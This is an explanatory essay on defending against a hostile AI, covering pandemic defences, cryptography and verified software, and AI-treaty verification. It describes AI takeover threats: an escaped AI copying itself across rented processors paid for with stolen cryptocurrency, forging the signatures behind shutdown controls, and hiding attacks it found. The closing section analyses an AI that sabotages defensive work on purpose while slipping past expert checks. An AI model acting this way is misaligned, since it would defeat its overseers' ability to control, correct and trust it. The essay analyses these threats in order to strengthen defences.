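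Patel and colleagues use a model of a single room to work out how good the masks must be. Infectious people add pathogens to the air, and ventilation, filters and natural decay remove them, until the two balance. If d is the number of people per cubic metre, I the fraction of them who are infectious, b the volume of air a worker breathes per hour, t the hours worked, r the number of pathogens an infectious person sheds per hour and x the number that causes an infection, then the worker stays safe if:

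Pᵢ × Pₒ × λ ≥ d × I × b × t × r / x

Pᵢ and Pₒ are the masks' protection factors for air going in and out, and λ is the rate at which the room loses pathogens, in air changes per hour. Because the three are multiplied together, clearing pathogens from the room faster can make up for less protective masks.

In one of the report's severe cases, an emergency worker spends 100 hours in enclosed spaces with one infectious person per ten cubic metres, so d × I × b × t is 10. With 10,000 pathogens shed per hour, the right-hand side is 100,000/x. With the 2.5 air changes per hour that the report recommends for vital workplaces, and masks with a factor of 100 each way, the left-hand side is 25,000, and the worker is safe if infection takes at least four pathogens. If the masks' factor is only 10, the left-hand side is 250, and the worker is safe only if infection takes at least 400.

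American regulators assign these masks a protection factor of 10, roughly the level that 95% of wearers should exceed in a workplace. In tests where people simulate work, the average is between about 100 and 1,000. Both numbers are reasonable for their purpose, but an epidemic spreads through the worst fits as well as the average ones. The tests also measure leakage, which is easier to study than infection. When Snyder-Beattie gave his interview, his team did not yet know how well the masks fit after eight or ten hours. Beards break the seal, condensation builds up, and health workers dislike masks that make them hard to understand.

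The masks are uncomfortable, but stockpiling them would be fairly cheap. One mask can last six months without new filters, and tests suggest a shelf life of 20 years. A mask cost around $50 at the time of the interview, and Snyder-Beattie was fairly confident of getting that down to $10, or 50 cents per person for each year of storage. Thirty million masks would then cost $300 million, which a group of philanthropists could afford. Delivery would cost extra, and the masks would have to reach people quickly.

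Many industries already use these respirators as standard equipment, though a National Academies report found that hospitals had not fully explored using them. The American health and homeland security departments bought about 2.7 million in 2023 and 2024, enough for roughly one in six of the country's vital workers.

### Cleaner air

People wear masks only once they know about the danger, but air treatment can run all the time, so it also protects them from an outbreak that nobody has noticed. A filter captures particles as a fan pushes air through it. Far-ultraviolet lamps use short wavelengths that damage microbes but barely penetrate human skin, so they should be able to run in occupied rooms. One air change per hour, or the equivalent amount of disinfection, removes about 63% of airborne pathogens in an hour. RAND recommends 2.5 air changes per hour, or the equivalent, which removes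 about 92%.

Far-ultraviolet light is the least ready of the air treatments. The lamps are expensive and few buildings have them. Snyder-Beattie would like more studies of the lamps and counts them as part of a longer-term plan, because he doubts that anyone could install them everywhere within two years.

Snyder-Beattie's quicker alternative is glycol vapour, which is similar to the fog from theatre smoke machines. It dries out microbes and disrupts their membranes, and it works at concentrations too low to see. Studies in military barracks in the 1940s found about a 10,000-fold reduction in airborne pathogens, which he calls close to a best case. In an ordinary building, fresh air carries the vapour away, so he expects about a 30-fold reduction. In 2023 Christine Styles and colleagues reported that propylene glycol inactivated respiratory viruses and prevented airborne transmission. The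 United States already makes enough triethylene glycol to treat all its industrial floor space and many homes, mostly for processing natural gas. Nobody has worked out how to redirect the supply in an emergency, and the effects of breathing it for months need more study.

A pathogen that persisted in soil and dust would be much harder to keep out. The feared example is "mirror bacteria", hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. People would need shelters with fans that blow in filtered air, so that air leaks outwards through any cracks. Laboratories already keep mice without immune systems alive this way, and such a mouse costs only about ten times as much as an ordinary one. About 60% of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a high-grade filter, and Snyder-Beattie's team thinks people could make the filters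 from household insulation. These home shelters are still theoretical, so Patel and colleagues recommend building and testing prototypes. That is a sensible first step, since millions of people would have to improvise them.

### Detecting a pathogen nobody is looking for

Masks would not stop a quiet-spreading disease like the one in *AI 2027*, because no one would know to put them on. Doctors usually find a new disease when several patients have symptoms that standard tests cannot explain. This can work quickly, as when scientists sequenced the Covid virus within two weeks of the first cluster in Wuhan. But it works badly when symptoms come late, as with HIV, which spread for decades before anyone discovered it.

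Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for known pathogens. Analysts look for unfamiliar sequences or ones that are becoming more common. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project of about ten people, monitors wastewater at more than 20 American sites and has tried swabbing the noses of volunteers in Boston. It found that influenza C, which is so rarely reported that doctors hardly test for it, was about as common as influenza A in one city in Missouri. That is good evidence that the method finds pathogens other surveillance misses, though influenza C is a known virus and was not designed to evade detection.

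The project's weak point is sensitivity. It expected that by the end of 2025 it could detect a new pathogen before 1% of the population had been infected. If cases doubled every 3.43 days, the infected share would rise from 1% to 50% in only 19 days. Detection at 0.1% would give 31 days of warning, but would require sequencing roughly ten times as much material. The plan's supporters think this would cost up to $100 million a year. For a slower disease, with cases doubling every ten days, the warning would be 56 days at 1% and 90 days at 0.1%.

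Patel and colleagues recommend a far larger system for the United States. It would read 145 billion short stretches of genetic code a day from wastewater at ten major airports, and 16 million longer ones from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. The exercises led them to propose better biological surveillance and early warning, among other capabilities.

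A warning is useful only if people act on it. Most people might ignore a report of a strange genetic sequence in sewage if nobody they knew was ill. The warning would help a country much more if it had stored masks that it could distribute within days than if it had to start making them.

### Vaccines and drugs

People can't wear masks forever, so the plan depends on medicine to end the emergency. Covid vaccines took almost a year to develop. Even 100 days would be slow compared with the spread of the Omicron variant, which Snyder-Beattie says infected about 80% of China's population in six weeks. Some pathogens resist vaccination altogether. Researchers have sought an HIV vaccine for 40 years without success, partly because the virus attacks the immune cells that a vaccine relies on.

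Stockpiling medicines works against known diseases, such as smallpox. The United States spent more than $1 billion on over 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine after the attacks of September 2001. Snyder-Beattie estimates that an attacker might spend between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of that, and could choose a different disease. The blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a RAND assessment that biology now favours the attacker in nearly every respect except access to funding, equipment and knowledge.

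Snyder-Beattie accepts that attacks are cheaper but thinks defenders should win in the long run. Anything that reproduces needs delicate molecular machinery to take in nutrients and copy itself. There should always be some molecule that jams this machinery, as antibiotics do in bacteria. The defender can choose the molecule after seeing the pathogen, and can use ten different ones at once. Poisons can also jam the machinery in human cells, but they don't spread by themselves.

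AI is making progress on drug design. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bound to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing a drug, Axios reports. Testing a drug for safety and then producing hundreds of millions of doses still takes time. Snyder-Beattie did not expect a general system for producing new antibiotics and antivirals on demand within two and a half years. Until such a system exists, physical defences have an advantage because the same mask filters out every airborne pathogen, including ones that nobody has thought of.

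### Could these measures stop an epidemic?

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argues that they could make a "clean victory" for the AI unlikely. He considers three measures that would work in the background. Better air would cut transmission 4-fold, tests that told people within hours that they were infected would cut it 3-fold, and a modest boost to the immune system would cut it 1.5-fold. Together they give:

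4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A disease's basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks if measures push the number below 1. For measles, the most contagious disease known, R₀ is usually estimated at 12 to 18. An 18-fold cut brings it to between 0.67 and 1, so Buterin is right that measles would stop spreading, though with no margin if R₀ is 18. A 10-fold cut, his more cautious figure, would not be enough.

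A worse pathogen with an R₀ of 30 would still infect 1.7 people per case after the full 18-fold cut, but it would spread far more slowly. If each case takes ten days to infect the next, the outbreak would take about nine months to grow from one case to a million, instead of about 41 days. Nine months is long enough to produce a vaccine even if the vaccine takes twice as long as RAND assumes.

Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent, and two of them probably aren't. Quarantine keeps infected people out of offices, schools and shops, where air treatment also prevents infections. Suppose 80% of transmission happens in such public places and 20% at home. If air treatment cuts public transmission 16-fold, the total falls 4-fold, because 0.8/16 + 0.2 = 0.25. If quarantine cuts public transmission 6-fold, the total falls 3-fold. With both measures, public transmission almost vanishes,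 but the 20% at home remains, so the total falls 4.8-fold instead of 12-fold. Adding the immune boost brings the reduction to 7.2-fold. Filters and lamps in homes would restore much of the loss, but they are harder to install everywhere.

Partial adoption weakens the protection even more. If a measure cuts transmission f-fold where it applies, and it applies to a share c of transmission, then a fraction 1 − c + c/f remains. If each measure covers half of transmission, the three cut it only 1.6-fold, 1.5-fold and 1.2-fold, or 2.9-fold together. The table shows how many people each infected person would infect, assuming an R₀ of 3 for the original Covid virus and 15 for measles.

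| Measures in place | Total cut | Original Covid | Measles | Hypothetical, R₀ of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, independent | 18-fold | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 90% coverage, independent | 11-fold | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Everywhere, but air and quarantine overlap | 7.2-fold | 0.4 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 50% coverage, independent | 2.9-fold | 1.04 | 5.2 | 10.4 |

So half-finished biodefence would nearly stop another Covid but do little against something as contagious as measles. Respirators could make up much of the difference once people had been warned. The first row is the hardest to achieve, since it needs nearly universal coverage and rapid tests for unknown infections, and those tests are still being developed. Buterin grants that many of his measures look unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but replies that *AI 2027* also assumes enormous technical progress by 2030, and that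 people would have some of it too.

### What an AI could still do

Buterin argues that even imperfect defences could help. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it from trying. Snyder-Beattie makes a similar argument, and the RAND report by Guerra and her colleagues counts preparedness as a deterrent to human attackers. The argument is more convincing for people than for AI, because a terrorist who expects an attack to fail may give up, while a patient AI can wait until it has found a way around the defences or added other weapons.

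A hostile AI could still attack in many other ways. Buterin's calculation leaves out mirror organisms and the mosquito-sized killer drones that *AI 2027* forecasts from 2029. Snyder-Beattie says that cyberattacks and drones complicate his own plan, and that it would not withstand a nuclear war followed by a plague. Vermeer's team found that an AI could also cause extinction, more slowly, by releasing a few hundred megatons of industrial gases that warm the planet far more powerfully than carbon dioxide, if it could evade international monitoring. These methods are slower, more visible or harder to arrange than releasing a disease, so better defences against pandemics would still help.

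Biodefence would help least against an AI that took over without killing anyone. In *AI 2027*, people lose control through ordinary lobbying, good advice and an arms race, two and a half years before the pathogens appear. An AI that ran the government and the factories could leave everyone alive and still keep control permanently. It could also cancel the stockpile. Masks would not change what happens in 2027 in the scenario, though a population that could survive a plague would be harder to threaten. If a conflict broke out, many people would have to go to work to repair hacked systems or shut down data centres, and respirators would let them do so during an outbreak.

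Spending on a stockpile can be worthwhile even if the stockpile has only a small chance of helping, because it takes so little time to build. If $300 million made one ready in two years instead of three, the chance of having it before AGI would rise by 13.6 percentage points, using the 45% hazard rate from the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues. If half of all AGIs would be catastrophic and the stockpile would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred, the risk of catastrophe would fall by about 7 in 10,000. The reduction expected in the memo on brain emulation was only 3 in 100,000 for a billion dollars. The one-in-a-hundred figure is a guess, and anyone who thinks a superintelligence would always find another method should put it much lower.

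Biodefence would also be useful even if no AI ever turned hostile. Snyder-Beattie cites a Center for Global Development estimate that there is a roughly even chance of a pandemic at least as bad as Covid within 25 years. He puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1–3%. A government could justify the masks on those grounds alone.

### Which kinds of biodefence create dangers of their own?

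Some research on medicines could also help attackers. The Soviet Union ran a large institute for studying plague, and most of its staff thought they were protecting people from the disease. A smaller group inside it used their results to work on weapons. The other scientists could not have avoided this by being careful, since they didn't know the group existed.

AI makes open research more useful to both attackers and defenders. Guerra told Axios that she worries less about drug companies' data, which they already keep private, than about the free tools and datasets that universities and research institutes publish. RAND's nine proposed measures include protecting those tools and data, controlling access to materials and watching for signs of misuse. Guerra would still build large "biodata factories" to help cure diseases, but would let only legitimate scientists see the most dangerous datasets.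 Anthropic has similarly withheld protein design and some other biological research abilities from general users of its most capable model.

Such limits may slow the search for vaccines and drugs, so medical defences involve a trade-off between speed and safety. Physical defences mostly avoid it, because making better masks, filters and lamps teaches nobody how to make a pathogen more dangerous. A state planning an attack might still want masks for its own people, as it might want vaccines. Governments can speed up the physical defences now, while they are still deciding who should have access to the data.

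## Do cryptography and verified software protect against AI, or does AI defeat them?

A hostile AI would need access to other people's computers long before it needed a pathogen. To act against its developer, it would have to steal passwords, forge instructions or break into infrastructure such as power stations. Cryptography and verified software could block some of these steps however intelligent the AI is, because they rely on mathematics rather than on outwitting it. But AI is now very good at mathematics, and in 2026 researchers used it both to strengthen these defences and to find weaknesses in them.

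### Four kinds of guarantee

Most encryption on the internet depends on a problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. With RSA, a method from 1978, each user multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the result. Anyone can use the published number to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the primes, and finding them means factoring a number hundreds of digits long. People have studied factoring for about 350 years, according to the computer scientist Steven Bellovin in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026). The same mathematics produces digital signatures, which let a power station tell a genuine command from a forgery. Cryptographers can often prove that breaking such a scheme would mean solving the underlying problem, but nobody has proved that the problem is hard, as Hurst explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026).

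Information-theoretic security holds however much computing power an attacker has, because it doesn't rely on a math problem being hard to solve. Its simplest form is the one-time pad, which shifts each letter of a message by its own secret random amount. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts six scrambled letters. One key turns them into LAUNCH and another, equally likely, turns them into CANCEL, so the eavesdropper can learn only the length of the message. But the key must be as long as the message and can be used only once. Couriers can carry enough keys for a military command link, but not for billions of people using the web.

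A similar method prevents forgery. The sender and receiver share two secret random numbers, a and b, both smaller than a large prime p. The sender treats the message as a number m and attaches a tag:

t = a × m + b (mod p)

"Mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. To a forger who has seen one message and its tag, all p values of a are still equally likely, so a forged tag for a different message has a 1/p chance of working. If p has 39 digits, that chance is at most 1 in 10^38, even for a superintelligence, as long as the two sides use fresh numbers each time.

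A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and his friend says that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of getting twenty answers right in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty right answers therefore convince him that the colours differ, but he still can't tell which ball is red. Modern versions can show that a computer ran a program correctly on data that the checker never sees.

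Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that software or hardware meets a stated specification. Such a proof can cover every input a program might receive, while testers can try only some of them.

| Guarantee | What it depends on | What it could deny a hostile AI | What the AI could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption and signatures | A problem staying hard | Reading passwords in transit, forging commands and software updates | Solve the problem or steal the secret key |
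| One-time pads and tags | Secret random keys delivered in advance | Reading or forging commands, even with unlimited computing power | Copy the keys or corrupt a courier |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Usually a problem staying hard | Lying about what a computer did | Supply false data or use a hidden computer |
| Formal verification | A good specification and reliable hardware | Entering a machine through a software flaw | Exploit anything the specification leaves out |

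None of these methods protects against people who misuse their legitimate access. If an AI persuades an engineer to sign a malicious update, the signature is still valid. Organisations can split a key so that at least three of five officials must cooperate to use it, which forces the AI to deceive three people instead of one. This would not have stopped Agent-5, the AI in *AI 2027* that gains power by advising officials, because the officials would have signed its orders willingly.

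### What AI found in 2026

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. In 2024 the American standards agency, NIST, therefore published "post-quantum" replacements. The main two, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To break them, an attacker has to find the grid point closest to a given location, which is easy in two dimensions but seems to be extremely hard in hundreds. The designers chose grids with a regular algebraic structure to keep the keys small.

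On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by its AI, that exploits this structure. For some lattice problems, its running time grows roughly like n^(log n) instead of exponentially, where n is the size of each structured part. Doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 would raise a running time of 2^n from 2^1024 to 2^2048, but one of n^(log₂ n) only from 2^100 to 2^121.

The attack is still useless in practice. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, explains that the standards keep n at 256 and gain security by adding more parts. Breaking even their weakest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer. The group recommends continuing the switch. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking in 2022 why the standards did not accept larger keys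 in return for a less structured and probably safer problem. He never got an answer that fully made sense to him. His question seems more justified now, since Anthropic reported no improved attack on unstructured lattices.

Two days later, news came that America's National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods, because AI companies had told the government of weaknesses in some cryptography already in use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had learned of the discovery through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the discovery was new and valid. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to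 be able to use it.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA told operators to look for all elliptic curves except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521, but it still accepts RSA as a stopgap. Bellovin reads the advice similarly. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's guidance already recommended P-384 and long RSA keys in 2025. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, head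 of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

A better algorithm could break small elliptic curves but leave larger ones secure. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about the square root of 2^256 steps, or 2^128. At a billion billion steps a second, it would take around ten trillion years. A hypothetical attack that needed only the cube root, about 2^85 steps, would take about a year and a half at the same speed. Against a 384-bit curve, that attack would still take 2^128 steps.

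### Can anyone rely on a problem staying hard?

The evidence that a problem is hard has always been that many clever people have tried and failed to solve it. That evidence is weaker once AI can try approaches nobody thought of. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that AI might break public-key encryption because the mathematical assumptions behind the encryption were shaky. The warning came at least partly true within three months.

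Disproving an assumption does not always produce a usable attack. In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held belief that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. But an impractical result can be the first step towards a practical one, and other researchers have already used the refutation to devise slightly faster attacks on structured lattices, according to CIRG.

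Failed attacks also make the surviving methods more credible. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing strengthens cryptography, and Valsorda is reassured that the laboratories examined ML-KEM and ML-DSA and found nothing worse. This reasoning assumes that the AI reported everything it found, but a misaligned AI could hide an attack.

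The usual precaution is to combine two schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. If each had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the combination would have a 1% chance. The real figure is probably higher, because an AI that can break one scheme is more likely to break the other. Engineers can also design systems that let them replace an algorithm quickly, which the NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* treats as part of the switch. For the few links where a forged order would be disastrous, such as those that carry commands to nuclear forces, governments could pay for one-time keys, whose security doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve.

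### How much does a faster switch help?

The switch may already be too late to protect some secrets, because adversaries can record encrypted messages today and read them once they can break the encryption. If a secret must last x years, the switch takes y years and a practical attack is z years away, then some secrets will leak whenever x + y is greater than z. The NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, and for those x + y is almost certainly greater than z.

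Forged signatures are probably more useful than old secrets to an AI attempting a takeover, because a forged command can shut down a power line or install software on millions of machines. Signatures don't have to keep anything secret for years, so defenders only need to finish replacing them before attackers can forge them. But that replacement is further behind than the switch to post-quantum encryption, which Martin reports already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Valsorda says the new signatures are far less widely available. A computer that accepts the new signatures also stays vulnerable for as long as it accepts the old ones.

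Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own switch to quantum-resistant encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NCSC still asks organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. At the 45% annual hazard rate from the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, the chance that AGI has not yet arrived is about 70% at the end of June 2027 and 9% at the end of 2030. At a 10% rate, the chances are 94% and 65%. Finishing in mid-2027 instead of at the end of 2030 would therefore raise the chance of being ready before AGI by 61 percentage points at the higher rate and 29 at the lower, far more than the gain from hurrying any long project. Much of the work consists of software updates, so more engineers and firmer deadlines could bring it forward. One such deadline, for American national security systems, falls on 1 January, according to *NSA urges faster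 move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

The risk of catastrophe would fall much less, because an AI that can't forge signatures may still find a flaw in the software that checks them.

### Proving that software has no way in

Many break-ins begin with a memory error. For example, a program might set aside space for 100 characters, receive 200 and write the surplus over neighbouring memory, where an attacker can use it to take control. If a program is proven never to make such errors, attackers cannot break into it this way.

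Such proofs have taken too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying the about 8,700 lines of code in seL4, a small kernel (the core of an operating system), took 20 person-years. At that rate, verifying the 30 million or more lines of the Linux kernel would take roughly 70,000 person-years.

AI could sharply cut the cost of verifying software. It can already help write very long machine-checked proofs, such as the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge wrote with Claude. Proofs about software tend to be long and tedious rather than deep, which should make them easier to automate.

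How much protection a proof gives depends on what it covers. The seL4 team proved that the kernel's code does what its specification requires. A proof that takes less work might show only that a program can't make a memory error while its input is below a set size. A longer input could still cause a memory error, and the program could give a dangerously wrong answer without one.

A much simpler program can check such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. But someone still has to check the specification for gaps. For example, if it only requires a sorting program to produce a list in the right order, a program that throws its input away and returns an empty list meets it. An AI that wrote both the program and the specification could leave a less obvious gap on purpose. Most proofs also assume that the chip works as its manual describes.

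### Does the advantage go to attackers or defenders?

AI could find flaws faster than people can fix them. Maintainers have to confirm each flaw and write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and then users have to install it. If AI found 100 flaws a week in a program whose maintainers could repair only 20, more than 4,000 known flaws would remain unrepaired after a year, and anyone who stole the list could use them to attack the program's users.

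Even releasing a fix can help attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack any computer that doesn't have the fix yet. Defenders who find a flaw first still have one advantage, since they can release a single fix for everybody.

Vitalik Buterin thinks that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours defence. He accepts that attackers would find many flaws if they alone had a superhuman bug finder. Once everyone has one, though, developers will run it before they release their code and leave attackers with nothing to find. He expects some flaws to survive, either because people's intentions are complicated or because companies will tolerate bugs in software that doesn't matter much, but he argues that neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive. He also cites a falling rate of bugs in the best software, but he took the trend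 from an AI tool's survey, which is weak evidence.

An attacker needs only one serious flaw, so defenders have to find them all. If a program has 50 exploitable flaws and the developer's AI has a 95% chance of catching each, the chance of catching them all is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If engineers shrink the critical part of the program until it has only five flaws, the chance rises to 77%. A proof could rule out a whole class of flaws at once, so that no attacker could exploit them, however intelligent. This supports Buterin's view for small, carefully specified components.

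It supports him much less for the software and machines that people already use. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years and says that "tech on the cheap" has left organisations exposed to old weaknesses. A better bug finder can't secure an old factory controller whose manufacturer has gone out of business.

Buterin replies that *AI 2027* assumes 100 million copies of a superintelligence, which would be much weaker than the scenario supposes if they could not write secure code. But the best programmer in that scenario is the hostile AI itself, and people would be unwise to let it secure their systems. They would need another AI that was loyal to them and nearly as good, which is why Buterin wants to stop any single developer's AI from getting far ahead. He is probably right about where cybersecurity is heading, but an AI takeover could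 happen before it gets there.

### Could states use these tools to check an AI treaty?

Countries that agreed to limit AI training would want to check each other's data centres without revealing their own models and code. Buterin points out that much of the hardware needed for good cybersecurity would also help with such checks.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme of this kind in 2023. While a chip trains an AI, it occasionally records a hash of the AI's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. The developer later declares how it trained the AI, and inspectors check that the declared training leads from each recorded hash to the next. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could in principle show this without revealing the weights or the training data. Inspectors would need to visit only a random sample of chips.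 If a forbidden project used 1% of a country's declared chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Zero-knowledge proofs are not ready to check a whole training run, because producing one usually takes thousands of times as much computing as the original calculation. Spot checks are more realistic. If a proof took 1,000 times as much computing, proving a random ten-thousandth of a run would add 10% to the run's computing. The December findings also matter here, because many of the most compact zero-knowledge proofs use pairing-based cryptography, a relative of elliptic curves that is on the NSA's list of methods to look for. Someone who broke it could forge a proof that a forbidden training run had never happened. Proofs built from hashes avoid this weakness but are larger.

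Secure hardware has a different problem, because the country under inspection owns the chips and can take them apart in a laboratory. Inspectors would also need to know that the chips they rely on contain no hidden circuits. Buterin mentions IRIS, a project that uses infrared light to look through the silicon of a finished chip, but only as a starting point. He expects that manufacturers will have to design critical chips for inspection from the beginning. That wouldn't help with chips already in use, and a government could hide others. Buterin also worries that military projects will demand exemptions, which he thinks would leave out the most dangerous work.

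His emergency brake, which stops AI chips unless they receive three signatures each week, also depends on cryptography. An AI that could forge the signatures could keep its chips running after people tried to stop it. A chip may stay in use for years, so its makers would need a safe way to replace the signature method, and an AI could attack the replacement process too.

### Money and computing that nobody can halt

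The same tools could help an AI that had escaped its developer. Spending cryptocurrency requires only a valid signature, so the network has no way to distinguish an AI agent from a person. Decentralised computing markets let people rent out spare processors to strangers. An AI could earn or steal cryptocurrency, use it to rent processors in many countries, and copy itself to new ones whenever an owner switched one off.

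This would work better for a small AI than for a large one. The strongest systems need thousands of closely connected chips, and most chips connected that way are in big data centres whose owners governments can find. Payments on most blockchains are also public, so investigators could trace some of the money even if they couldn't stop the payments.

The December findings may make theft easier. Bitcoin's signatures use a 256-bit elliptic curve, the kind Valsorda suspects. Bitcoin's price fell to a two-year low after the NSA's warning (Constantin, 2026, *Prince: 'assume anything that uses RSA' after NSA encryption guidance*). Tsai notes that four bitcoin wallets, untouched since the currency's first year, each moved 50 coins to newer, safer addresses. If the curve is breakable, an AI that knew how to break it could take other people's coins instead of earning them. A bank's management could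 order its signatures replaced, but users of a decentralised currency first have to agree on a replacement, and nobody can make them adopt it.

Technology that keeps computing private could also hide the development of dangerous AI. Some chips can keep a customer's data and programs hidden from the owner of the data centre. Hospitals have good reasons to want this, but the owner might not notice an escaped AI or a banned training run among the customers. Treaty inspectors would need chips that keep the details private but still report how much computing a customer uses and for what kind of work. Companies that sell private computing have little reason to add this reporting unless governments require it.

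Verified software protects whoever controls the computer. If a hostile AI took over a data centre and replaced its software with flawless code, people could not hack their way back in and would have to cut the power or seize the building. This is a reason to verify the shutdown controls of AI data centres first, while people still control them, and to keep a physical switch that no software can override.

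## Can defences hold against an AI smarter than the people who build them?

Better filters and verified software each block one method of attack. An AI smarter than its opponents could look for another method, or interfere while people were still building the defences. Vitalik Buterin and Daniel Kokotajlo argued about this in July 2025, when Buterin published a critique of *AI 2027* and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, answered it point by point. Other AI safety researchers joined in. Buterin accepted for the sake of argument that superintelligence arrives soon and that the first one is misaligned. He and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether people would still have a chance against it.

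### Buterin's argument

Vitalik Buterin reasons mostly from the scenario's own assumptions:

1. Technology improves enormously within a few years. Even in the ending where everyone dies, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029.
2. The leading AI would not be the only one to benefit. If it can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest AI should be able to fit buildings with filters, lamps and sensors.
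3. An attack would therefore meet much better defences than today's, and would probably leave many people alive.
4. The risk of such a partial failure would deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose.

Buterin adds three preconditions. Local authorities, whether human or AI, must run physical security, including protection against disease and drones, so that the hostile AI doesn't control all of it. The AI must be unable to hack every country's defences at once. And it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences. Buterin thinks physical security could become more local or more centralised. Some countries already have local police forces and others have national ones, and governments could choose locally developed, open-source tools or all depend on one contractor, such as Palantir. He hopes a simultaneous hack can be prevented because he is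 optimistic about cybersecurity.

On persuasion, he welcomes the internet breaking up into smaller communities, and wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them of manipulation. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person helped by an AI only slightly less intelligent than itself. Giving everyone such an AI would take too long, but it might be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and key company staff, because everything important in *AI 2027* happens within one election cycle.

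An analyser would catch lies more easily than good advice given for a bad purpose. In the scenario, officials come to trust Agent-5 largely because its advice is useful, and checking each piece of advice might not reveal the AI's goals.

### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, rejects the idea that other people would share in the progress. He imagines that during 2028 the leading AI companies absorb, join or crush their competitors. Wonderful technologies still appear, but nearly all of them come from misaligned AIs belonging to the American leader, OpenBrain, or its Chinese rival. Nobody else could build an analyser good enough to check Agent-5, and American leaders would not trust a Chinese one. Putting a loyal AI on everyone's phone also requires knowing how to make an AI loyal, which nobody in this ending has worked out. Eli Lifland, another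 of the forecasters, thought it mattered more whether people could find a reliable way to tell if an AI is aligned, which the hostile AIs would have to stop them from doing.

A hostile AI asked to build defences could deliberately do the work badly instead of refusing. The researcher Tom Davidson doubted that it could do this without being detected, and suggested a check. A company would ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI left out, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could then train the AI to stop holding back.

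Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could easily list ten things OpenAI should do to stop a few people from gaining unaccountable power, and that the company is quite plausibly doing none of them. This causes no scandal, he said, because people don't agree on what the company should do. A misaligned AI could likewise show off many defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it.

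The neglect would be hard to spot. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest AI would miss a fifth of the experts' 50 ideas simply because judgments differ. It would miss ten on average, and anything from seven to thirteen would be unremarkable. An AI that deliberately left out three crucial ideas would miss about twelve. Counting the missing ideas wouldn't expose the deliberate omissions, so the experts would need to know already which ideas were crucial. Comparing lists also doesn't catch an AI that proposes the right vaccine and then does the research slowly.

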